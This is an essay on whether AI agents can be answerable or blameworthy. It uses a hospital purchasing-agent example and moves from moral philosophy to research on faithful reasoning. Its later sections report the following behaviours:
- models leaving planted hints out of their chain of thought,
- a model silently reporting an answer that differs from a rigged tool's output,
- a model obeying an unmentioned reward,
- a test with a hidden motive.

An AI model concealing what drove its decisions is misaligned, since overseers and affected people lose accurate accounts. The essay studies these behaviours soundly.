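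Defenders of the link between obligation and blame can point out that babies are never blameworthy and don't seem to have obligations. But babies don't understand reasons either, which would explain their lack of obligations just as well. A better test is someone who understands reasons but is not a fitting target of resentment. If Shoemaker is right, some autistic adults come close to this description, and it would be absurd to conclude that they are less obliged to keep their promises. So either Shoemaker is wrong about them or obligation doesn't depend on being a fitting target of resentment. Darwall's defenders could reply that disapproval is also blame, and that these adults can merit it. But then an agent that merits disapproval but never resentment could be obliged to answer without ever being blameworthy in the narrow sense.

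### Duff on answerability and liability

R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes having to answer for something from being liable for it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant committed the offence. If it succeeds, he must answer for the offence, and can do so by offering a defence, such as that he was protecting himself. Duff (2018) explains in *Responsibility and Reciprocity* that the defendant needs only enough evidence to create a reasonable doubt, and that the prosecution then has to disprove the defence. If it can't, the court acquits him, because he was answerable for what he did but not liable to conviction.

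Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) uses the same distinction to separate strict answerability from strict liability, an idea that Maximilian Kiener has since applied to harm without fault. Duff's *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* (2019) argues against Shoemaker that answerability works similarly in moral life. For example, a man whose friend fails to turn up for a drink can ask what happened before he decides whether to be angry.

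Duff holds that those who call someone to answer take on duties too. They must treat the person with respect, attend seriously to the answer and be ready to answer to that person in turn. They also need some idea of what counts as a good enough answer. If the hospital group had already decided to replace the planner and asked for its reasons only as a formality, it would not be calling the planner to answer in Duff's sense. The duty to answer in turn is harder to apply to the planner, because the manager would have to be ready to justify herself to a piece of software, which many people would find very odd.

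In Duff's account, a court calls a defendant to answer before it decides whether to condemn them. The trial therefore shows that someone can be answerable without being blameworthy on a particular occasion, which everyone already accepted. An agent that could never be blameworthy would be more like a defendant whom no court could ever convict, which raises the question of what purpose the trial would serve.

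### Gardner's basic responsibility

In *The Mark of Responsibility*, Gardner says that even a society that abolished all criminal sentences and civil remedies should think twice about abolishing trials. He thinks it is valuable in itself for people to publicly account for what they did. He distinguishes *consequential responsibility*, having to bear the unwelcome consequences of a wrong or mistake, from *basic responsibility*, the ability to offer justifications and excuses.

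Gardner's favourite example comes from England in the early 1990s, when several women were on trial for killing men who had abused them. Either provocation or diminished responsibility, as a defence, would have reduced murder to manslaughter. Diminished responsibility was easier to establish for at least some of the women, but their campaigners wanted provocation. A woman who pleads provocation argues that she had good reason to become so angry. If she pleads diminished responsibility, she attributes the killing to her disturbed state of mind and gives up the claim to have been acting as a rational adult. Gardner concludes that an excuse is a way of asserting basic responsibility, because only someone who can explain herself in terms of reasons can offer one.

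The explanation has to be intelligible, but it doesn't have to be good. Someone who says he hit a stranger because the stranger looked at him has given a reason, though a terrible one. If another person had pushed him into the stranger, he could explain what happened, but he would be describing a cause rather than giving his reason for acting. The ability to explain one's actions also has to last. Courts consider whether a defendant was sane at the time of the crime, and also whether he is fit to plead at the trial.

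Gardner and Duff disagree about whom people answer to. Duff thinks it is someone with the standing to ask. In a reply to Duff, Gardner describes basic responsibility as an ability to give an account to anyone who cares to listen, whether or not the listener has a right to it. But they agree that responsibility is about more than blame, and Gardner endorses the philosopher J. R. Lucas's complaint that traditional accounts are "too blame-centred".

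Gardner thus defines responsibility without mentioning blame in any of its senses. This doesn't show that a responsible agent could be permanently beyond blame, since he treats basic responsibility as a requirement for blameworthiness. But it gives a reason to want accounts from agents that could never be blameworthy, if any exist. Part of that reason may not apply to the planner, which might be able to state its reasons without wanting them to be good. Gardner bases the value of giving an account on the claim that rational beings can't help wanting good reasons for what they do, and he adds that this arguably doesn't apply to corporations.

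In *Why Blame?*, Gardner examines the bolder idea that people could hold one another responsible and give up blame entirely. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard recommend something like this, based on a clinical model in which clinicians hold patients responsible for harmful conduct but avoid hostile attitudes and emotions towards them. Gardner replies that their worry about blame being counterproductive is a worry about reproach. A therapist who learns not to resent a patient may do the patient a lot of good, but this doesn't show that the patient never merited resentment. *Answerability Without Blame?* similarly distinguishes blame as an attitude from blaming as a speech act. People can refrain from either towards an agent that is entirely blameworthy.

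### Pereboom's answerability without desert

Derk Pereboom thinks that everyone is answerable, but he argues in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014) that nobody deserves blame in the *basic* sense. To deserve blame in this sense is to deserve it simply for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of any good that blaming might do. His best-known argument starts with a man whom neuroscientists manipulate into deciding to kill someone. The man reasons in an ordinary way and acts on selfish desires, but he doesn't seem to deserve blame. Pereboom then changes the story step by step until the man's ordinary history and circumstances cause his decision. He finds no difference along the way that could make the man deserve blame.

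Pereboom nevertheless thinks it is legitimate to ask wrongdoers why they acted as they did and whether they think it was right. If their reasons are bad, others can urge them to consider what their conduct shows about them, to apologise and to change. The aims are to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help wrongdoers improve. In later work Pereboom calls this moral protest and is willing to count it as "blame". He gives up any blame that implies the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, including resentment and indignation insofar as they imply this. Protest of this kind seems possible in practice. Menges, in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, cites Watson's description of Gandhi and King as confronting their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way.

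To separate answerability from blameworthiness, Pereboom needs deserved blame to require more freedom than openness to moral criticism does. *Accountability, Answerability, and Freedom* (2016) argues that the main arguments for this difference can all be resisted. If the same freedom is enough for both, someone free enough to merit criticism may also be free enough to deserve blame.

A second difficulty is that resentment may have nothing to do with deserved suffering. Shoemaker (2020), in *Fault Lines in the Foundations*, argues that angry blame aims at acknowledgement and that any pain is a side effect, like the wear on a car's tyres when someone is sent back to the shop for milk. Rudy-Hiller goes further and suggests that philosophers who study deserved harm and those who study resentment are working on different subjects. If either is right, people could be fitting targets of resentment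 even if nobody deserves to suffer. Pereboom would then have shown that people can be answerable without deserving blame in his sense, but not that they can be answerable without being blameworthy.

Shoemaker also worries that justifying blame by its future benefits leaves no objection in principle to blaming the innocent. This problem is less serious for a demand for reasons than for blame, since an innocent person can answer the demand and face nothing further. It is more serious for the protest that may follow, since to protest is to imply that the person did something wrong.

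### If Smith is right

If Smith is right, an agent that can justify how it treats other people is open to moral criticism for treating them badly, and needs no further capacity to merit resentment. So the planner could not be morally answerable to the clinic for cutting off its supply of gloves if even the most callous reasons would leave the planner beyond blame. It could still be answerable for a particular brief without being blameworthy, because it had good reasons or an excuse. It could also be answerable only in non-moral matters, such as how carefully it compared prices. The hospital group could require the planner to record its reasons, and could learn from the record, without deciding whether the planner was answerable in Smith's sense.

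Smith's argument doesn't settle whether the planner can be both answerable and blameworthy or neither. If the planner can treat harm to outsiders as a reason, the argument implies that it can be blameworthy, even if it feels no guilt and can't suffer. Anyone who thinks it can never be blameworthy therefore has to deny that it is morally answerable, however sensible its explanations sound.

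## Why an AI agent might not be a fitting target of blame

Philosophers have offered several grounds for exempting AI agents from blame. An agent might be unable to suffer, lack regard for others, lack consciousness, have values that other people gave it, or be unable to judge reasons. Some of these would also remove the planner's answerability, so it matters which of them applies. In the table, "blame" means resentment, indignation and guilt.

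| Ground for exemption | Does it rule out blame? | Does it rule out answerability? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't suffer | Only if blame implies that its target deserves to suffer | No |
| It can't feel what others feel | Only if blame calls for a response that requires empathy | No |
| It can neither feel with others nor see their interests as reasons | Yes for Shoemaker, no for Talbert | Yes, where other people's interests are at stake |
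| It isn't conscious | Probably, if blame calls for felt guilt | Only if weighing reasons requires consciousness |
| Others shaped its values | Disputed | No, if it can still weigh reasons against those values |
| It can't judge reasons at all | Yes, unless it can show regard in some other way | Yes |

### Suffering and punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. He considered the weapon's designers, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less the designers and the officer control what it does. But Sparrow didn't think the weapon could bear responsibility either, because nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the potential casualties or to an officer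 who had to take responsibility for something they couldn't control.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people often want retribution when someone has been harmed, but if a robot did the harm, there may be no suitable target for it. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Danaher worries that people expect the law to deal with this desire and may lose trust in the law if it can't.

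Altehenger and Menges also doubt that blame can harm an AI system (*The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, 2024). Blame would have to cause the system pain, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or make its life worse. They think current systems probably feel no pain, and see little reason to suppose that such systems mind blame as most people do. The hospital group could frustrate the planner's goals by taking away its power to buy things, but it could do that without resenting the planner.

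An inability to suffer rules out blame only if blaming an agent implies that it deserves to suffer. Resentment implies this on Gideon Rosen's account, but on Peter Graham's it implies that the agent violated a requirement of respect, which an agent that can't suffer might conceivably do. If neither insults nor prison could hurt a swindler, he would be very hard to punish, but his victims wouldn't obviously be wrong to resent him.

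Whether an agent can suffer has no bearing on whether it can justify a decision. Sparrow himself supposes that the weapon had reasons for its attack, though they didn't justify it. So if the planner is exempt from blame only because it can't suffer, the clinic's manager can still sensibly ask the planner why it gave the buyer such wide powers.

### Regard for other people

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to AI and exempts existing systems from all of them. On accountability, he gives the example of a phone that fails just as its owner is about to buy something on sale. The owner has good reason to be frustrated, but the anger that goes with accountability responds to a lack of regard and involves an urge to retaliate, which makes no sense towards a phone. Tollon argues that AI systems can't show poor regard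 because they can't weigh other people's interests. Like psychopaths, they can't take up the point of view of those they harm.

This argument combines two incapacities that have different effects. In Shoemaker's theory, an agent can have regard for people either by feeling with them or by seeing their interests as reasons. An agent that feels nothing for the clinic's manager might still treat her need for gloves as a reason to keep the contract. It would be answerable for cancelling, because it could compare the reasons for and against. It might not be exempt from anger either. But Shoemaker also thinks the aim of anger is an acknowledgement made from the victim's point of view, which could require more than seeing her needs as reasons.

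An agent that can't see her need as a reason at all couldn't explain why it cancelled the contract instead of keeping it, since it would see nothing in the clinic's favour. It might still be answerable for choosing one glove supplier over another. Tollon says that psychopaths are answerable but not accountable, which could suggest that an AI agent with the same limitations would be answerable too. But if psychopaths are answerable only where other people's interests aren't at stake, then by the same comparison the planner would be answerable for the prices it paid but not for what happened to the clinic.

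### Consciousness

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, or able to feel pleasure and pain. As Altehenger, Menges and Schulte report in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Véliz thinks that because algorithms aren't sentient, they lack desires and aren't agents at all. If she is right, algorithms have no reasons of their own to give, so they are neither answerable nor blameworthy.

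Altehenger and colleagues disagree, and go through four theories of what a desire is:

- a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about
- a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, where the function can come from design as well as from evolution
- a state of a learning system that treats certain outcomes as rewards
- a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure.

Only the last theory seems to require consciousness. Even if that theory is right, they think it is too early to rule out desires in AI systems, because researchers disagree about which physical or functional properties consciousness depends on.

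In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) also denies that an agent must be conscious to be responsible. List thinks an agent must be conscious to matter morally for its own sake, which is a separate question. A company can make decisions and answer for them even if it has no experiences.

Consciousness matters more to blame, at least if blame calls for guilt or remorse. According to Gogoshin's summary, Miranda Fricker thinks blame aims to inspire remorse in the wrongdoer, and describes remorse as a "pained moral perception" of the wrong. An agent with no feelings couldn't have this kind of remorse.

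A lack of consciousness would rule out answerability only if it prevented the agent from weighing reasons, which is what Shoemaker requires of an answerable agent. He pairs answerability with pride and regret, which are also feelings, but other people's disapproval of a poor decision can be fitting whatever the agent feels about it afterwards.

### Values that others have shaped

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot couldn't be responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. They think robots are similar to manipulated people, because engineers give robots goals and values that the robots can't get rid of. If they are right, the planner is exempt from blame. The replacement is also exempt in the variant of the case, where its preference for savings comes partly from the scores the planner gave it.

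Altehenger and colleagues reply that the main defenders of such arguments, including Pereboom, are concerned with whether manipulated people deserve harmful blame. Other kinds of moral assessment require less. If evil neuroscientists had made a man ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues also point out that humans start life with desires they didn't choose and acquire others by learning, as some AI systems do.

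List compares developers with parents, who do much to shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is imperfect because developers can choose what to reward and test the results far more systematically than parents can. This is a good reason to assign developers more responsibility than parents, but a weaker reason to think that the agent is responsible for nothing.

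An agent can be answerable even if its values came from someone else. A manipulated person can usually still explain why he acted and recognize the reasons against it. This fits Pereboom's view that people can be answerable without deserving blame. Gogoshin says it is widely accepted that the usual arguments against deserved blame don't undermine answerability as T. M. Scanlon understands it.

Training could remove answerability if it left the agent so rigid that it would do the same thing whatever reasons it encountered, like the person under hypnosis in Fischer and Ravizza's example. The problem would then be that the agent can't now respond to reasons, and it would be just as serious if the rigidity had arisen by chance. But the planner's history does give the manager more people to question. If training taught the planner to value savings above everything else, she can ask its developers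 why they rewarded that.

### Judgement about reasons

In Shoemaker's theory, an agent is answerable only if it makes judgements, and Tollon argues that AI systems make none. His premise is that they can give only technical explanations of how they produced an output, not justifications, which have to appeal to standards outside the system, such as those of law or medicine. When a diagnostic tool recommends a treatment, a doctor can judge whether to follow the advice, but Tollon denies that the advice is itself a judgement.

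Tollon's paper came out in 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and his examples include self-driving cars, diagnostic tools and Netflix. An agent built on a current language model can write a defence of the buyer's powers and reply if the manager objects. So AI systems now produce statements that at least have the form of justifications.

The reasons an AI agent states for its actions may not be its actual reasons. In a paper accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges denied that models such as ChatGPT could explain or justify how they had reached their decisions. Only tests on current agents can establish how often their stated reasons are accurate.

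Tollon's premise also wouldn't establish his conclusion. A woman who can no longer speak can weigh a decision carefully without being able to justify it to anyone. An agent could similarly make judgements but report them badly, or give reasons fluently without making any judgements. Checking whether the planner writes a different brief when the records mention the clinic would give better evidence of judgement.

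Tollon considers a more modest demand, which Daniel Tigard calls *technological answerability*. A system has this if it can recognise when people want an answer and respond accordingly. Netflix, for example, could tell a viewer that it suggested a show because of what she watched before, or because of a sponsorship deal. Tollon thinks such answers might satisfy people, but worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in how they design their systems. The viewer would learn what caused the suggestion, which is useful, but not a reason that the system took to justify it.

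### List's comparison with companies

List is more optimistic than Tollon that AI agents could be responsible, because some organised groups are already responsible agents without being human. In one of his examples, a ferry company was sloppy throughout, but after an accident the law didn't seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap.

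The existence of a gap isn't enough to make something responsible, as List recognises. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which hardly any human is responsible, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. List's conditions for being fit to be held responsible are that an agent can:

- make judgements about what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to them
- get the information it needs to assess its choices
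- control which option it takes.

Companies can meet the first condition through procedures such as ethics committees, and outsiders can then challenge their decisions by giving reasons. Philip Pettit calls such agents *conversable*. In 2021 List saw no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't be fully conversable, though he didn't claim that any was.

A company may be conversable only because its employees are, and an AI system has no employees. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. This seems right, but then the comparison with companies can show only that responsible AI agents are possible, not that the planner is one.

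List's three conditions don't explicitly require suffering, empathy or consciousness. If they are sufficient, as List assumes, an agent is fully fit to be held responsible when it judges how its decisions affect other people and has enough information and control. This is close to Smith's view that a morally answerable agent needs nothing more to be blameworthy. However, List says little about blame. The measures he discusses are mainly fines, compensation and the loss of a licence to operate, and an agent could be a suitable target for those without meriting resentment.

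### Indifference as a ground for blame

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy even if they have no capacity for moral judgement. An earlier, unpublished version of the argument, "How Robots Can Be Blameworthy", begins with a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. A self-driving taxi with the same goal does the same thing in the same situation. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if the driver's indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, the taxi is blameworthy too.

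They take their theory of blameworthiness from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. An agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains the act. A missing desire can explain the act only if the agent could realistically have had it and acted differently. Similarly, a lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the failure of aliens to bring eternal life can't, even though it would have saved the crops. The taxi's engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people. Nobody could have given a dog that desire, so the theory doesn't imply that dogs are blameworthy.

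Excluding dogs this way makes the taxi's blameworthiness depend on how easily its engineers could have built it differently, which looks more like a reason to blame the engineers. Tollon would also reject the starting point, since he thinks AI systems don't care about anything and any values they stand for are those of the people who designed and deployed them.

Altehenger and colleagues have in mind a fairly mild kind of blame, which they connect with attributability. It consists in judging the taxi ruthless and disapproving of what it did, without resentment or indignation. If they are right, an AI agent could merit disapproval without being answerable. The clinic's manager might correctly describe the planner as callous towards outsiders, but asking it to justify itself would be pointless if it couldn't see why outsiders mattered.

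### Blaming a system that isn't blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming AI systems can make sense even if no AI system is ever blameworthy. Whether a system is blameworthy depends on whether it is morally responsible for what it did, but they think whether it makes sense to blame the system depends on what the blame achieves. They use "blame" broadly enough that even calmly unfriending someone on social media can count.

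One of their examples is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. People who blame it can discuss what is wrong with its priorities, much as people discuss the wrongs of slaveholders who died long ago. Pedestrians can protest to make clear that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands them. Onlookers can signal which norms they are committed to.

Blame can also help people manage their relationships with AI systems. Altehenger and Menges imagine a system trained to put planning the work of a household's staff before its other jobs. When it starts neglecting the plans to search the internet for deals, the household stops relying on it. Altehenger and Menges count this change in the relationship as a kind of blame.

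Altehenger and Menges claim only that these benefits are a reason to blame AI systems, and that other reasons may outweigh it. For example, blaming a system might let the company that designed it off too easily. The usual objection to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is that it is unfair to them, but Altehenger and Menges think this objection has much less force if blame can't harm the target. *Robots to Blame?* concludes instead that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong. It bases the charge of irrationality on rational constraints that govern blame and related responses, such as resentment and forgiveness.

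Altehenger and Menges make a good case that blame can be useful, though the manager could probably achieve as much by condemning the hospital group. The exception is a conversation with the planner about what it did. That benefit of blame depends on answerability, because the planner would have to be able to explain and defend its decisions.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also focuses on ways of holding machines responsible rather than on widening the definition of a moral agent. He accepts that the resulting responsibility will differ from the robust kind people ascribe to one another.

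Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and treat responsibilities as something societies assign because doing so is useful. In maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm the ship caused, which helps when the owner is out of reach. Nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest similar treatment for AI agents that have no identifiable owner. A court could treat the planner this way even if the planner were no more answerable than a ship.

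### Grounds that would leave the planner answerable

If the planner could have treated possible harm to an outsider as a reason against letting the buyer act alone, the manager can sensibly ask it to justify the brief and the powers it gave the buyer. This holds even if the planner can't suffer, feels nothing for the clinic, isn't conscious and got its values from training, though anyone who thinks that weighing reasons requires consciousness will deny that an unconscious planner could do so. If one of these facts about the planner exempts it from resentment, it is answerable but not blameworthy in the narrow sense. Disapproval may still be fitting if it judged badly.

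Smith would agree that this planner is answerable but would deny that any of these facts exempts it from resentment. If Smith is right about what resentment requires, the planner cannot be both answerable to the clinic and permanently exempt from resentment.

Suppose the planner can compare prices and delivery times but never treats a fact about an outsider as a reason. It could answer the hospital group's questions about savings but not the manager's question about the gloves. If it doesn't weigh reasons at all, and only writes text that reads as if it did, asking it to justify anything would be a mistake. The manager would have to ask the people who built and deployed it.

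## Whether AI agents can give their own reasons

If the clinic's manager asks the planner why it let the buyer act alone, the planner will almost certainly give her a sensible explanation. But she can't tell from the explanation alone whether it gives the planner's real reasons.

### Four kinds of reply

When someone asks an AI agent why it did something, the reply may be any of four things.

| Kind of reply | What the planner might write | How to check it |
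|---|---|---|
| A log of what happened | "I started the buyer on Monday and let it act alone on contracts under $10,000." | Compare it with the system's own records |
| A causal explanation | "My training rewarded finishing quickly, and delegating is quick." | Change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes |
| A justification made up afterwards | "Asking a human about hundreds of small contracts would have cost more than it saved." | Judge whether the argument is any good |
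| The justifying reasons it acted on | The same sentence | Find out whether the cost of asking influenced the decision |

A made-up justification and a true report of the planner's reasons can be identical word for word. The difference is whether the planner treated the burden of asking as a reason to grant the buyer's powers when it granted them. Only a report of the reasons the planner acted on is an answer in the full sense, because only then does the manager learn about a judgement the planner made.

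A justification made up afterwards may still show that the decision was defensible, and the hospital group could adopt it as its own reason for keeping the limit. But if the manager refutes it, the planner may well do the same thing next time, because that argument played no part in the decision.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can fall short by including something that wasn't part of the real reasoning or by leaving out something causally important, according to an instruction to models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for a full answer. If a stray formatting mark had led the planner to choose $10,000 rather than $5,000, the planner could report this faithfully without justifying the choice.

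### What the people affected need

Tigard's technological answerability requires much less than a report of the agent's reasons. As Tollon describes it, an answer only has to help a user understand the immediate cause of what the system did. The planner would meet this standard if it replied that the glove contract fell below the limit for acting alone. The manager would then know how the contract came to be cancelled, but not why anyone had thought the limit acceptable.

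Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives two reasons for making AI decisions explainable. People who use a system need to understand it to know what they are doing. People affected by its decisions can also rightly demand reasons, and he thinks discussions of explainable AI tend to neglect these people. So the manager has a claim to an explanation because of what happened to her clinic, even if nobody at the hospital group wants to know how its software works.

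Coeckelbergh also points out that people rarely expect an explanation to cover the whole chain of causes. They want the part that bears on their concerns, and he suggests asking them which part that is. The manager may want to know whether anyone checked who else was using the contract, and she probably has no interest in how the planner's developers trained it.

Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes that only humans can really give reasons, so he assigns the duty to the people who develop and use AI. But even if he is right, it matters whether the agent's reports are accurate. The hospital group's purchasing director may have only the planner's account of why the buyer had such wide powers. If she passes on a justification that the planner made up, the manager will get an answer from a human that is no more accurate than the planner's.

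### Planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this text reflects what caused the answer, researchers can give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

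Anthropic's researchers ran tests of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, for example, and another supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the models had acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models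 didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

These percentages depend heavily on the method, so none of them can be taken as the general rate at which AI models give their real reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, and Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit. Grading the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent.

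Models acknowledged the hint about the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time and the hint about the professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time. When the hint was that the model itself had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it only 35.5 percent of the time. This is worrying for an agent like the planner. If it had copied the $10,000 limit from an earlier purchasing agent's settings, that is the kind of influence the planner would be most likely to leave out of its reasoning.

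Young also searched for keywords in both the reasoning and the final answers. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. They may simply have left it out because he asked them to select an answer, not to explain how they reached it. In either case, someone who sees only an agent's final message may miss an influence that is plain in its written reasoning.

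Newer models may be harder to check by reading their chain of thought, which could be entirely accurate and still omit most of what led to a decision. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

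### Experiments on introspection

The manager asks her question after the event, so the planner would have to report on a past decision. Researchers disagree about whether language models can report on their own internal states or only guess at them.

A model processes text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations that text in capital letters produced in Claude Opus 4.1 and subtracted those that a control text produced. The difference roughly represents the idea of capitals. Lindsey added it to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed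 the concept.

Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They almost never reported one when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and often added details about their experience that nobody could verify.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the manager's question. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model decided whether it had meant to write the word at least partly by checking its earlier internal state. Tampering with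 that state can therefore make a model say it intended an output it never chose.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense, because a model might only be detecting that something is unusual. They tested this with prompts that pushed the model towards a concept while leaving its activations unaltered. Four publicly available models often reported an injection anyway, even after explicit instructions on how to tell prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has the necessary access.

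Singh and colleagues also argue that an accurate report isn't enough. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. The report would often be right, but the system wouldn't be representing the state as its own. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly meets this objection by identifying internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where the model locates it, but a mere anomaly detector would also have components like these.

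This dispute may matter less for the planner than it seems to. A woman who explains why she is carrying an umbrella usually thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Singh and colleagues recognise this as another way of knowing one's own attitudes, and criticise the claim that models can inspect their hidden states. To give its reasons, the planner needs its reply to depend on what drove the decision, but it doesn't need to observe itself deciding.

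### Reporting how much each consideration weighed

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh different considerations. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. For each option, the character multiplied each attribute's value by its weight and added up the results, then chose the option with the higher total.

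The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights. They then used a new set of each model's choices to estimate the weights it had learned. They asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, but in separate conversations, so it couldn't look back at its choices and work out the answer. Common sense wouldn't help much either, since a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

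The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, compared with close to zero for the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. A correlation of 0.54 is far better than guessing, but it leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained. A model's report could easily be correct that size mattered more than ceiling height but far off on how much more.

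Training made the models' reports more accurate. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as it happened. This limitation is less serious for answerability, because people also often know what they care about without watching themselves decide.

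Other results are mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. A model may be able to report on some of its internal processes and not others, so a good result on condos doesn't guarantee an accurate report about delegation.

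### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI published an attempt to train a model to admit its failures. After its main answer, the model wrote a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. The training scored the confession only for honesty, and this did not affect the main answer's score, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. It often confessed to shortcuts that its main answer had concealed, and its honesty improved modestly with training.

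This is encouraging, but a confession covers whether the model did what it was told, while the manager wants to know what the model thought justified the decision. A model also can't confess to a failure it hasn't recognised. If the planner never noticed that the brief left out other organisations, it could honestly report that it had followed all its instructions.

### Turning internal activity into text

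It may be possible to find an agent's reasons without relying on its own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information in the activation.

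The researchers used the method to investigate a misleading report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to do a calculation with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence the output, supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

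In another experiment, the background instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in text descriptions of the model's activations, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the unmentioned reward had influenced its choice.

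These descriptions can be wrong too. They often include false details about the text the model has just read, such as quotations that aren't in it. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar errors about the model's reasoning would be much harder to detect. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur over several words are more likely to be true.

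The method did help in a test where researchers had given a model a hidden motive. An AI auditor that used the descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for an auditor that had only other tools for examining the model's internals.

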